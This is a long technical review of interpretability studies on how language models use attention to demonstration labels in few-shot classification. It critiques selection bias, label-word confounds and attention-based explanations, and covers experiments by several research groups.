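Finding a boundary of this kind also doesn't let us predict the next label. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if two boundaries that fit the old points put it in different classes. In the plane, a new point is ambiguous for 8 of the 14 separable labellings of four points (57%), but for only 32 of the 242 separable labellings of sixteen points (13%). In 128 dimensions, a seventeenth point in general position is ambiguous for all 65,536 labellings of the first sixteen.

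This is why the accuracy of a classifier on hidden states should be measured on texts that weren't used to fit it. Cho and colleagues do this for the classifier that predicts a sentence's class from the hidden state at the forerunner token, so the large number of dimensions can't by itself explain the high accuracy.

### Picking the best head

One of Cho and colleagues' curves shows the "best" induction head in each layer, scored by correct label assignment, the share of a head's label attention that goes to the correct label. For each input, they calculate this share for every head in the layer and keep the highest, then average the highest shares over all inputs. The "best" head can therefore differ between inputs, and they choose it using the correct answer.

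This procedure would produce a high curve even if every head performed at chance. Suppose the 64 heads in a layer have independent, normally distributed scores with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 64 scores would average 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, or about 0.73. Averaging over 512 inputs would make this figure look precise but wouldn't lower it. If the same head had to be used for all 512 inputs, each head's average score would have a standard deviation of only 0.1/√512 = 0.004, and the highest of the 64 averages would be about 0.51.

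Real heads aren't independent, which reduces the effect, but their scores could easily vary by more than 0.1. For example, four heads could each put all their label attention on a different one of the four demonstrations, regardless of the prompt's content. With two equally common labels, each head would average 0.5. But at least one scores 1 whenever the correct label appears in the prompt, so the "best head" would average 0.94. The attention of some real heads does depend on position, such as the lookup heads in Qwen3-4B that attend more to recent labels.

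Cho and colleagues compare the curve with the average over all heads, which is low. That doesn't control for selection, because averaging doesn't select a head. A fairer baseline would shuffle which demonstrations count as correct, then take the best of the 64 heads for each input, as the curve does. The curve's shape is somewhat better evidence than its height, since every layer has 64 heads to choose from. But heads with sharper attention have more variable scores, so the curve would be higher at a layer with many such heads even if none of them were more accurate.

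Neuroscientists call this problem circular analysis, or "double dipping", which *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes as using the same data to choose what to examine and then to test it. *A multivariate method to determine the dimensionality of neural representation* simulates a case close to that of label clusters, selecting the 15% of 534 voxels (small blocks of a brain scan) that best distinguished several categories. The brain's representation of the categories then appeared to have three dimensions, whether it really had one, two or three. Many voxels were selected because of noise, and since each one distinguished the categories in its own random way, the categories ended up neatly spaced.

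The map is less prone to this problem than the curve, because Cho and colleagues chose heads 32 and 9 for the whole layer rather than separately for each input. However, they show few examples, with one input in the main figure and four random ones in an appendix. Even if all four random inputs gave clean maps, the true share of clean maps could be as low as 47% at the 95% confidence level, since 0.47⁴ is about 0.05.

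Choosing the head on one set of prompts and testing it on another would remove the inflation from the score. For the map, a researcher could likewise fix the head, the axes and the boundary in advance, then count how many labels from new prompts fall on the correct side. Using prompts from MR, another collection of film reviews, would test whether the head sorts reviews in general. Gao and Gao choose each set of heads on one draw of prompts, confirm it on a fresh draw, and compare it with random heads from the same layers.

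### The label word

The remaining explanation is that the split comes from the label words, and would appear even if the model had ignored every sentence. New prompts can't rule this out, because the split would be real and reliable.

A transformer starts each token from an embedding, a stored vector that is the same wherever the token appears. The hidden state at a label token y is therefore

h = e(y) + c

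where e(y) is the embedding and c is everything that the layers have added so far. Before the first layer, c is zero. All the "positive" tokens are then at one point and all the "negative" tokens at another, as Cho and colleagues show in a diagram. The forerunner tokens are all at a single point, because they are all the same colon.

These ready-made clusters can be mistaken for an understanding of the text. They inflate Cho and colleagues' nearest-neighbour measure, on which unrelated vectors score 12.5%. If BGE M3 groups the texts neatly by class, the label tokens' neighbours match BGE M3's more often simply because the label tokens also form one group per class. Cho and colleagues estimate that this adds 12.5 percentage points for each label after the first, so the overlap would start at 25% with two labels and 75% with six, before the model had processed anything. Later layers add to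 the embedding instead of replacing it, so the bias can persist through the model.

In one experiment, Cho and colleagues used letters as labels, which removes the meaning of the words. But if "A" always stands for the same class, all the "A" tokens still start from one point and all the "B" tokens from another, so the clusters remain. Removing the clusters would require assigning the letters without regard to class.

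A permutation test wouldn't catch the problem either. Shuffling the colours breaks the link between each point and its own label word, so a split that came entirely from the words would look highly significant. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a better baseline, which is to run the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. In its BERT example, a simple classifier trained on the random network's hidden states could predict the sentiment of unseen sentences better than chance, probably because a random network scrambles the words of a review without deleting them. A random copy of Llama 3 would also give every "positive" token the same starting vector, so its label tokens might well form clusters too. The paper also suggests subtler comparisons, such as resetting only some of the layers or using a partly trained version of the model.

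### Two kinds of information in one token

Cho and colleagues tested what information a label token holds by giving some texts the wrong label. They trained one nearest-average classifier on label tokens and another on forerunner tokens, which come before the label, so the second could learn only the class of the text. They then applied both classifiers to label tokens from SST-2 and MR, with correct and wrong labels.

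When applied to label tokens, the classifier trained on forerunner tokens often identified the text's class even when the label was wrong, so it was not simply detecting the label word. Compared with its accuracy on forerunner tokens, it was more accurate when the label was correct and less accurate when the label was wrong. Its accuracy declined after layer 35. The classifier trained on label tokens gave what the paper calls extreme results, presumably because it almost always predicted the class named by the label, which made it nearly always right on correct labels and nearly always wrong on wrong ones.

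So simple classifiers can decode both the class of the text and the identity of its label from a label token's hidden state. The map uses hidden states from layer 30, where both should still be present.

An example shows why the map can't separate the two. Suppose a head's mapped label representations each have two entries. The first is 1 after a positive sentence and −1 after a negative one. The second is 3 for the word "positive" and −3 for "negative".

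| Sentence | Label | Representation |
|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | (1, 3) |
| negative | negative | (−1, −3) |
| positive | negative | (1, −3) |
| negative | positive | (−1, 3) |

A prompt with correct labels contains only the first two kinds. They form two tight clusters 6.32 apart, and a single principal component explains all the variance. If the head lost all its information about the sentences, the clusters would still be 6 apart, and the plot would look almost the same.

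The two kinds of information support different explanations of the answer. A query at (2, 0) matches labels by their sentences, which is how in-context learning is supposed to work. A query at (0, 2) matches the label word. This could happen if the model had already used what it learned in training to judge the last review positive, and the head then found the word "positive" in the prompt. With correct labels, both queries attend to the same tokens. A wrong label, such as (1, −3), still gets attention from the first query but little from the second.

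A plot can distinguish the two causes of the clusters only if it combines prompts with different labellings, or if some demonstrations in one prompt have the wrong label. All four clusters then appear, and colouring them once by sentence and once by label shows which difference is larger. Flipping every label in a prompt isn't enough, because the prompt then contains only the last two rows of the table, which also form two tight clusters. Arbitrary labels have the same problem if "foo" always follows a positive sentence, although "foo" at least has no meaning that a query could match.

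### Changing one thing at a time

Gao and Gao separated the two causes by experiment. Their three main models were Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and SmolLM3-3B, and most of their labels were arbitrary. They wrote pairs of prompts that were identical token for token except for the part they wanted to study, such as one sentence or the labels. Because the prompts in each pair line up exactly, activation patching shows how much of the difference between them a given activation carries.

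Some such patches are uninformative. In Qwen3-4B, swapping the two labels throughout the prompt moved the margin by −7.18 nats, and patching the keys and values at the label tokens in every layer reproduced this shift exactly. Gao and Gao point out that the patch would match the swap exactly in any transformer, even one with random weights. The prompts differ only at the label tokens, so once those tokens' keys and values match the other prompt in every layer, every other position must produce the same results as in that prompt. A patch can reveal how the model works only if it leaves something out, for example by changing the values but not the keys.

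They did this in the eight Qwen3-4B lookup heads with the sharpest attention. The table shows the average change in the margin, in nats, with 95% intervals in brackets. A negative number means the patch moved the model away from its original answer.

| Difference between the prompts | Patching values | Patching keys |
|---|---|---|
| Labels exchanged throughout | −2.16 (−2.41 to −1.90) | +0.56 (+0.44 to +0.69) |
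| One sentence replaced by one of the other class | +0.10 (+0.07 to +0.14) | −0.55 (−0.67 to −0.44) |

In these heads too, the label's identity acts through the values and the sentence's class acts through the keys. The sizes in the two rows can't be compared, because the first change affects every demonstration and the second affects only one.

The eight heads account for only part of each effect, about 30% for the labels and 19% for the sentence. Gao and Gao report this separation of keys and values in individual heads only for Qwen3-4B. In SmolLM3-3B, patching keys and values together at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 produced 2.94 nats of the 5.55-nat effect of exchanging the labels. In Llama-3.2-3B, replacing one sentence moved the margin by only 0.23 nats in total, so there is less effect to trace.

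Yu and Ananiadou also exchanged labels but concluded that attention caused most of the change in the prediction. They tracked attention to the word "foo", which moved to other positions when they exchanged the labels, whereas Gao and Gao tracked fixed positions. If a head keeps attending to the demonstrations whose sentences match the query, its attention to "foo" will fall when "foo" moves away from them, and the values at the matching positions will now encode "bar". Both results are therefore consistent with a head that matches sentences and copies whatever label follows them.

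The +0.56 effect matters most for interpreting the label map. The sentences were the same in both prompts, so the effect shows that the label word also changes the keys, and that in these heads the change works against the new answer. Cho and colleagues' map shows a head's keys. If head 32 resembles the heads in Qwen3-4B, some of the distance between its clusters could come from the label words without helping the head choose the right demonstrations. This comparison is uncertain because head 32 belongs to a much larger model and the map uses ordinary label words.

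### When the labels are ordinary words

Gao and Gao also measured how much the meaning of the label words contributes to the answer. They wrote the same prompts with natural labels, such as "animal" and "food", and with those two words exchanged. If M_nat and M_flip are the margins for the two versions, each scored by the labelling in its own prompt, then

R = (M_nat + M_flip) / 2 and P = (M_nat − M_flip) / 2

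R is the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations, and P is the part that follows the meaning of the words. In Qwen3-4B, the margin was 5.40 nats with natural labels and 0.35 with exchanged ones, so R is about 2.9 and P about 2.5. The two parts were also similar in size in the other two models. Nearly half of the margin with natural labels is therefore P, which would favor the same answer whatever labels the demonstrations had.

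The balance depends on model size. In the Qwen3 family, P was slightly larger than R at 0.6 billion parameters but only 73% of R at 8 billion. The margin with exchanged labels rose from −0.03 to 1.05 nats over the same range, so the largest of these models followed the demonstrations even when they contradicted the meanings of the words. Llama 3 70B is larger still and may depend less on word meaning, but a map with correct labels cannot show whether it does.

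Cho and colleagues gave their classifiers label tokens with wrong labels, so they could have run a better test. Drawing the map for head 32 with half of the labels flipped would show whether a point's position depends on its sentence or on its label word.

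## Whether attention to a label decides the answer

Researchers can test whether attention causes a model's answer by changing the attention and seeing whether the answer changes. They began doing this in 2019 with small text classifiers and have since tried it with language models. Their results suggest that attention to the labels is a cause of the answer in the few-shot tasks they tested. But the attention weight on a label doesn't determine how much that attention affects the answer or whether it makes the label more likely.

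### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied BiLSTM classifiers, an older kind of network that reads a text in both directions and produces one hidden state per word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these states, with one weight per word, and an output layer turns the average into an answer. At the time, researchers often highlighted the words with the largest weights as the reasons for the answer.

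If attention weights are the reasons for a model's answer, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the answer. Jain and Wallace deleted one word at a time, ranked the words by how much each deletion changed the output, and compared this with their ranking by attention. The average rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, was about 0.34 on SST and only about 0.1 on a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the real ones but left the output almost unchanged, and often found them. For one negative film review, the model's attention focused on the word "waste". With the attention on "was" instead, the output was still 0.01, where 0 means "negative".

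In a simpler network that processes each word separately, attention matched a gradient-based measure of importance much more closely, with a correlation of 0.69 on SST compared with about 0.39 for the BiLSTM. A plausible reason is that a BiLSTM's hidden state at "was" also holds information about the words around it, so moving attention there may hardly change the average. Something similar can happen in a few-shot prompt. In the made-up head from the film-review prompt, each of the two "negative" labels has a weight of about 0.18. If their value vectors are similar, moving all of that attention to one of them would leave the head's output almost the same, whereas moving it to the "positive" labels could change the answer.

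Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately, without finding a model that would produce them. Reviews in one of the datasets average 179 words, and the output is a single number, so it isn't surprising that many sets of weights give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be an explanation without being the only one.

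Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed learned attention by training them with equal weights on every word. On AGNews, this lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960, so that dataset can't settle the dispute. On a set of hospital records, where the task was to identify patients with diabetes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They then gave the BiLSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.753 with the BiLSTM's weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights. Finally, they trained whole models to give the same answers as the original with different attention. This was possible, but the new attention differed less from the original than Jain and Wallace's altered weights did. The simpler network also usually scored lower with the new attention than with the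 original, and reached only 0.503 on the diabetes task.

The BiLSTM's attention marks informative words, but this doesn't show that the attention caused its answer to a particular text. A network can attend to useful words and still give the same answer when its attention changes. Wiegreffe and Pinter's results support using attention as a clue to what matters in the input. They give less support to using it to identify the cause of a single prediction, as people may be tempted to do with a label map.

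### What the weight multiplies

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) raises a different objection, that the weight only partly determines what a head copies. Position j contributes the vector a_j W_O v_j, which is the weight a_j times the unweighted vector W_O v_j. The paper proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector, and also examining the weight and the length of the unweighted vector separately. A token with a weight of 0.5 and an unweighted vector of length 0.2 contributes a vector of length 0.1. A token with a weight of 0.1 contributes a vector three times as long if its unweighted vector has length 3.

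Length is an improvement on weight alone, but it has no sign. Let w be the direction in the final hidden state that raises "negative" relative to "positive". Leaving out later layers and the final normalisation, position j adds this much to the margin in favour of "negative":

c_j = a_j (w · W_O v_j)

Suppose two heads each put 0.3 of their attention on the same "negative" label, and the vectors they copy have the same length. If w · W_O v_j is 0.5 for one head and −0.5 for the other, the first adds 0.15 nats and the second subtracts 0.15, even though an attention plot would show the two heads as identical.

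A single head can also copy different things from the same word in different prompts. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, averaged each head's behaviour over a large body of text and used the average as a baseline. They split a head's departure from the baseline into a part due to unusual attention and a part due to unusual values. For one token with a usual weight ā and a usual value v̄, the idea comes down to

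a v − ā v̄ = (a − ā) v̄ + a (v − v̄)

If the word "negative" gets exactly its usual attention, the first term is zero, but the second can still be large because the value vector at that label may hold information specific to this prompt. Ranking heads by attention alone would leave out the second term. Adler and colleagues ranked them by their total departure, and heads that earlier work had linked to in-context learning came out near the top.

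### Raising attention to function words

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed attention to function tokens, such as "the", "of" and commas, rather than to labels, in models that generate text. They added a constant of up to 2 to these tokens' attention logits in every head of every layer. They confirmed that this moved attention. A constant of 2 raised the average weight on function tokens five positions back by 16% in OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta, and by 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

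Dangal and Shakya mostly did not find the benefit they were testing for. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement at any distance. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5.03 percentage points, though this result comes from only two random seeds. OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and lost 0.3 points at 40 to 90. Inserting extra commas between clauses did help some of the models. They conclude that average attention mostly reflects a model's processing without controlling it, and that function tokens matter because of what their hidden states contain.

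The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Dangal and Shakya report the effects in points of "degradation", which they define as the fall in attention with distance. If that definition applies here, the experiment measured attention again, not the model's predictions. The shift in attention is also surprisingly small. Adding 2 to a logit multiplies its exponential by 7.4, so within one head a function token's weight would rise by as little as 24% only if function tokens already held almost 80% of the attention. They also confirmed the shift only at a distance of five tokens, although most of the null results are for longer distances.

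Dangal and Shakya also tested retrieval directly by having the models pick out one of four invented names, with filler text between the name and the question. When the name was 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B ranked it above the other three in 84.0% of trials, compared with 58.5% for LLaMA-3.2-1B. Attention falls faster with distance in the LLaMA model, so its lower score is what one would expect if attention mattered, though Dangal and Shakya say attention should have produced the opposite result. A better argument for their view is that both models did better at longer distances, where attention is lower, but they point out that the spacing between the facts also changed with distance.

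The intervention also raised attention to every function token, relevant or not, which is very different from changing the attention to labels. When Wang and colleagues re-weighted only the attention to labels, GPT2-XL's average accuracy rose by almost 17 points.

### Cutting the connections to the labels

*Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* reports a more relevant test. Cho and colleagues set the attention from the last colon to every label token to zero in all layers of Llama 3 8B, and accuracy fell by 10.22 points from 68.55%. Cutting the same number of random connections lowered accuracy by only 0.06 points. Removing the demonstrations lowered it by 17.90 points, so direct attention to the labels seems to account for a little over half of the demonstrations' benefit.

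The random cuts are a weak control because they match the number of connections but not the attention those connections carry. Most tokens in a prompt get very little attention from the last colon, so cutting those connections would do little damage anyway. A fairer control would remove the same amount of attention from other well-attended tokens.

The average of 10.22 points also combines two opposite effects. Cho and colleagues repeated the cut on prompts in which no demonstration had the correct label. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, as the cut extends up from the first layer.

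| Prompts | First 25% of layers | First 50% | First 75% | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −5.14 | −10.03 | −11.36 | −10.22 |
| Without the correct label | +2.08 | +2.05 | +5.40 | +22.95 |

When the demonstrations did not include the correct label, copying a label could only mislead the model. With its attention intact, the model was right 33.43% of the time on these prompts, compared with 50.65% when it saw no demonstrations. Cutting attention to the labels in every layer raised accuracy to 56.38%. The same cut raised the accuracy of Falcon 7B, another open model, by 29.26 points. These results are some of the clearest signs that attention to labels affects the answer, since removing it corrects a specific kind of mistake.

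They also allow a rough estimate of what the cut does when the correct label is present. If the labels in each dataset are equally common, about a quarter of the prompts in the main test lacked the correct one. For the average loss to be 10.22 points, the cut must have lowered accuracy on the other prompts by about 22 points, from about 81% to 59%. That is close to the 56% for prompts without the correct label. So once the model can't attend to the labels directly, it seems to make little difference whether the correct label is in the prompt.

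The same mixture affects the comparison between layers. In the second row of the table, extending the cut to the last quarter of the layers produces most of the gain. By the same estimate, it would lower accuracy by between four and five points when the correct label is present. The two effects nearly cancel in the average, so the slight improvement in the first row doesn't show that label attention stops mattering in those layers. The cuts always start from the first layer, however, so they don't show what would happen if label attention were removed only in the deep layers, where Wang and colleagues found it most predictive.

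### Predicting the output without the correct label

In their test on SST-5, Cho and colleagues turned each head's attention into predicted label probabilities. For each label l, they added up the head's attention on all the tokens of that label and multiplied by n, the number of tokens in the prompt:

o_l = n Σ_i a_i

A softmax over these values gives the predictions. The researchers compared these predictions with the model's own probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For the five heads with the lowest divergence in each layer, the fit was worse when the correct label was missing from the prompt, but still better than the random baseline.

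Multiplying by n makes these predictions depend on the length of the prompt. If two labels get 0.02 and 0.01 of the attention in a prompt of 100 tokens, the values are 2 and 1, and the first label gets a predicted probability of 73%. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the same attention gives 88%. In the film-review prompt, the made-up head puts 73% of its label attention on "negative", which the formula would turn into a predicted probability of more than 99.999% with 60 tokens in the prompt. The heads with the lowest divergence may therefore be the ones whose attention happens to have the right scale for this formula.

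Cho and colleagues describe one case in which attention to the labels clearly fails to predict the answer. They gave Llama 3 70B three names, each labelled with an occupation, and then a fourth name to label. When the fourth name was "Geoffrey Hinton", the prompt contained the correct label, "Researcher", and the heads in layer 31 attended to it. When it was "Michael Jordan", the prompt did not contain the correct label, "Athlete", and those heads attended only weakly to the labels and mostly to the attention sink. The model still gave "Athlete" a probability of 1.00, up from 0.89 without the demonstrations. The demonstrations may have helped by making it clear that the task was to name an occupation. This is a single example from one layer, and the model was already fairly confident, but it shows that demonstrations can help without supplying a label to copy.

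### Readers and brakes

In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao found heads that attend to labels and push the answer in opposite directions. They call the heads that do the final lookup "readers". Replacing the output of each of twenty readers with its average over many prompts lowered the margin by 0.74 nats on a new set of prompts, while doing the same to twenty random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02. The average margin on such prompts is about 0.68 nats, so the twenty readers account for roughly all of it.

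The "brakes" are the two dozen heads that lower the probability of the latest label. Removing them adds 1.39 nats and nearly triples the margin. In a trace of one prompt, the heads that wrote most in layers 29 to 34 were a mix of brakes and heads that help the answer, and they attended to the matching labels and the sink. Counting all attention to a label as support for it would therefore mistake some of the brakes for heads that support the label. Such opposition may be one reason the summed attention in Wang and colleagues' test had an AUC-ROC of only about 0.8, though they used older models.

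Removing heads one at a time can also fail to reveal the brakes. Gao and Gao did this for 288 heads in Llama-3.2-3B, and no single removal changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats. But when they removed together the 24 heads that looked most like brakes, the margin rose by 1.90 nats on new prompts. Removing the 20 heads most likely to be readers lowered it by 0.56 nats.

One head can do so little because even full attention to a label has a limited effect. If m is a head's attention on the labels, its direct contribution to the margin is at most

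m ‖W_OV Δ‖ ‖w‖ / ρ

Here W_OV is the product of the head's output and value matrices, Δ is the difference between what the head can read at the two labels, w is the output direction that separates them, and ρ is the scale of the final hidden state. A head with m = 1 can still contribute little if the other factors are small. In Qwen3-4B, no head directly contributed more than 0.2 nats, so a margin of 1.3 nats requires at least seven heads. When Gao and Gao replaced the query with one of the other class, 14 heads produced half of the direct change in the margin, and 46 produced 80%.

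They also tested whether a few stronger readers could replace the rest. Doubling the output of three readers raised the margin by 0.40 nats with one set of invented labels and 0.25 with another, but multiplying it by eight lowered the margin. Removing seventeen other readers lowered the margin by 0.89 and 0.50 nats, and multiplying the output of the remaining three by four reduced these losses only to 0.46 and 0.44. The other readers therefore seem to supply information that these three lack, not just extra strength.

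### A formula for reader attention

Gao and Gao also tried to predict how much attention a reader gives to the matching labels. Suppose a prompt has N labels, and n of them match the query's class. Set the logit of each non-matching label to 0, and write L for the logit of each matching label and S for that of the sink. If all the other tokens together contribute R to the softmax total, the attention on the matching labels is

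m = n e^L / (n e^L + (N − n) + R + e^S)

The formula is just the softmax with its terms grouped. The empirical claim is that L, R and S stay the same for a given head when the number of labels changes. R and e^S appear only as a sum, so fitting the formula gives only two numbers per head.

They fitted these numbers on prompts with twelve demonstrations and two, three, four or six classes, so n was 6, 4, 3 or 2. The formula matched the measured attention to within 0.1 for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen3-4B and 124 of 125 in Llama-3.2-3B. The 0.1 threshold is easy to meet for heads with only a few hundredths of their attention on the matching labels, since a prediction of zero would pass. The median head in Llama had a largest error of only 0.02, which is stronger evidence for the formula. The same constants worked fairly well on prompts with one demonstration per class, with median errors of 0.07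 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama.

The formula's predictions failed on prompts with eighteen demonstrations. The median errors were 0.15 and 0.13, and the predictions were too high for more than nine heads in ten. For a head with e^L = 3 and R + e^S = 12, the formula gives the matching labels 18/36 (50%) of the attention when six of twelve labels match, and 27/48 (56%) when nine of eighteen match. In real heads, this total hardly grows because the sink's share stays nearly constant. For the sharpest readers in Qwen, the sink's share was 34% to 36% at both prompt lengths, and Gao and Gao can't yet explain why it stays fixed. Because the total on the matching labels hardly changes, the weight on one label can fall without its class losing influence.

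### The gate on the sink

The share that goes to the sink also depends on whether any label has appeared more than once. Qwen3-4B found the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60% to 80% with two, and 96% with six. Sixteen early-layer heads attend from each label to earlier copies of the same label, which helps produce the repeat signal that lowers the sink's logit. This signal, which Gao and Gao call a gate, applies to the whole prompt, so the model can retrieve a label that appears only once if other labels repeat.

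One experiment tested whether the gate affects the answer by changing attention. With the sixteen heads disabled, adding the signal by hand to prompts with four different labels raised the margin by 0.58 nats and lowered one sharp reader's attention to the sink from 0.91 to 0.37. Removing the signal from only the query vectors of twenty readers reduced the rise to 0.43 nats and brought the sharp reader's attention to the sink back up to 0.51. Removing a random direction had no such effect. About a quarter of the gate's effect therefore depends on how these twenty readers attend, and the rest reaches the answer in other ways. With a stronger signal, the fraction was about a third.

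Attention to the sink can also affect the prediction. Replacing the first token's value vector with the one from another prompt lowered the margin by 1.50 nats. In this model the first token is an ordinary word, and the heads copy whatever its value vector contains.

### The heads that write the answer

The readers collect the label information but contribute little to the answer directly. The final hidden state is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the heads and MLPs (the parts of each layer that process one token at a time), so Gao and Gao could calculate how much each part contributed to the margin. In Qwen3-4B, the margin averaged 0.68 nats. Attention in the last six layers added 0.66 nats, attention in layers 21 to 29, where most of the readers are, added 0.14, and the late MLPs subtracted 0.11. The late heads that raise the answer's score, which Gao and Gao call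 "copiers", convert what the readers added to the hidden state at the end of the prompt into scores for the labels.

They confirmed this with pairs of prompts that differed in the class of one demonstration's sentence. This difference lowered the margin by 1.80 nats. Patching only the outputs of twenty readers from one prompt into the other reproduced 1.08 nats (60%) of that drop. The effect shrank to 0.81 nats when they also held the inputs of the late attention heads at their original values, and to 0.39 nats when they held the inputs of the late MLPs as well. So the readers' output affects the answer partly through later heads, partly through MLPs and partly directly.

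In Llama-3.2-3B, by contrast, the twenty readers reproduced about half of the effect, and holding the inputs of later layers fixed did not reduce it. The same amount of attention to a label can therefore have different effects in different models, because the layers above the reader respond differently. In Qwen, a search for the heads with the largest direct effect on the output would mostly find copiers and could miss the readers that choose among the labels.

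### Routes that bypass label attention

After Cho and colleagues cut all direct attention from the last colon to the labels, Llama 3 8B still scored 7.68 points higher than it did with no demonstrations. Some of the label information may have arrived in two steps. The query's words come after the demonstrations, so they can attend to the labels, and the last colon can then attend to those words.

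Cho and colleagues propose another route, which they call shortcut induction. A prompt with four demonstrations contains shorter prompts with three, two and one. At each earlier colon, the model has already predicted the next label, so the last colon could copy from those predictions. When they cut the connections between all the colons, accuracy fell by 1.56 points. The route may matter more than this drop suggests, because in that test the model could still attend to the labels. Cutting the connections to the labels at the same time would show whether one route makes up for the other.

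Demonstrations also influence one another before the model reaches the query. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, using Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, on five tasks such as giving a country's capital or capitalizing a word. They first kept only the connections from each example's input to its output, and from the outputs and the query to the end of the prompt. They replaced the keys and values on all other connections between different parts of the prompt with ones from a prompt of random words. Unlike setting attention to zero, this keeps the prompt's format intact.

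With only the simple connections, the model kept at least 85% of its usual accuracy on three of the tasks but less than 60% on capitalization and capitals. Adding connections from earlier inputs to later inputs, or from earlier outputs to later outputs, brought it back to at least 90% on every task when the prompt had ten examples. The same connections worked in the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of the model. Most of this exchange between examples happened in the lower half of the layers, before the model combined the examples at the end of the prompt. The exchange mattered more when the examples could fit more than one task.

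Bakalova and colleagues also replaced the information that the end of the prompt received from the example outputs with information from other examples of the same task, and the model still did well. Its performance largely collapsed when the replacement came from examples that broke the link between input and output. The model can't copy an earlier output on these tasks, because the capital of a new country, for instance, is usually not in the prompt. It mainly uses attention to the outputs to identify the task. This differs from choosing between "positive" and "negative", so the results don't show how much a sentiment model depends on the same connections. However, they provide evidence that a value vector at one example's output can contain information from earlier examples, which the attention weight on that output doesn't reveal.

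Gao and Gao found that when the labels are ordinary words, the part of the margin that depends on their meaning comes mostly from outside the heads that retrieve labels. In Qwen3-4B, removing the MLPs outside the late layers lowered the margin by 3.8 nats with ordinary words as labels and by 1.1 nats with invented ones. These heads may therefore attend strongly to the "negative" labels even when much of the model's preference for "negative" comes from what it learned about the word in training.

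## Whether the model uses the geometry that a projection shows

A label map can accurately describe a head and still show structure that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. Three claims are easy to confuse: that the structure is present in the hidden states, that changing it changes the output, and that the model relies on it when no one intervenes. A plot can support only the claim that the structure is present. To test whether it affects the output, a researcher has to move hidden states within the structure. To test whether the model relies on it, the researcher has to remove the structure without changing the rest of the computation, which is much harder.

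### Separability and alignment

At the very end of the model, geometry does decide the answer. The model scores every word by taking the dot product of the last colon's final hidden state, h, with a fixed output vector for that word. "Positive" therefore beats "negative" whenever

h · (E_pos − E_neg) > 0

where E_pos and E_neg are the output vectors of the two labels. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, start from this fact and work out which arrangements of hidden states give correct answers.

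Let h_1, …, h_n be the hidden states of n queries. For any direction u, S(u) is the share of queries whose hidden states fall on the correct side of the flat boundary through the origin perpendicular to u. The separability of the hidden states, S*, is the highest value of S(u) over all directions, and u* is the direction that reaches it. Alignment requires that E_pos − E_neg point the same way as u* and that one of the two labels outscore every other word. Yang and colleagues proved that accuracy can't exceed S*, and that it equals S* if both conditions hold. The bound holds because S* is the maximum over all such boundaries, including the model's own, and competition from other words can only add mistakes.

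Separable hidden states can therefore still give wrong labels. In the made-up example below, each hidden state has two entries and E_pos − E_neg is (1, 0), so only the first entry affects the choice between the labels.

| Query | Middle layer | Answer if read there | Last layer | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | (3, 1) | positive | (5, 1) | positive |
| positive | (−1, 1) | negative | (1, 1) | positive |
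| negative | (1, −1) | positive | (−1, −1) | negative |
| negative | (−3, −1) | negative | (−5, −1) | negative |

The second entry separates the classes perfectly at both layers, so S* is 1 at both. But in the middle layer, the output vectors would give the right label for only two of the four queries. The later layers correct this by shifting each class's first entry by 2 in the right direction. If they also added 6 to the first entry of every query, the model would always answer "positive", although the classes would be as separable as before. If a word like "The" scored higher than both labels, the model would output neither label.

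### What demonstrations change

Yang and colleagues compared hidden states with eight demonstrations and with none, in seven models and on six datasets. They estimated separability by training a simple classifier on half of the hidden states and testing it on the other half. They measured alignment in several ways, such as the share of variance along E_pos − E_neg. In Llama2-70B, their main model, demonstrations raised accuracy by about 80 percentage points and sharply increased alignment, but hardly changed separability. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 4 to 24 produced the same pattern. The classes were already separable in the hidden states without demonstrations, and the demonstrations mainly helped the model turn that difference into the right word.

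The 80-point gain overstates how much demonstrations help the model choose between labels, because an answer counted as correct only if the correct label scored higher than every other token in the vocabulary. Without demonstrations, Llama 3 8B scored 0.30% on this test and about 51% in Cho and colleagues' tests on partly different datasets, presumably because their tests compared only the label words. Much of the gain must therefore come from learning to answer with a label at all. The measures based on E_pos − E_neg are better evidence of how well the model chooses between labels, since other words don't affect them.

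With demonstrations, separability rose quickly in the early layers and levelled off before alignment climbed. On SST-2, Yang and colleagues converted the leading directions of the hidden states into words. The words were unrelated to the task at layer 20, but "negative" was second on the list at layer 21. A plot of queries from a layer before this point could show two clean clusters even though the output vectors don't yet separate them.

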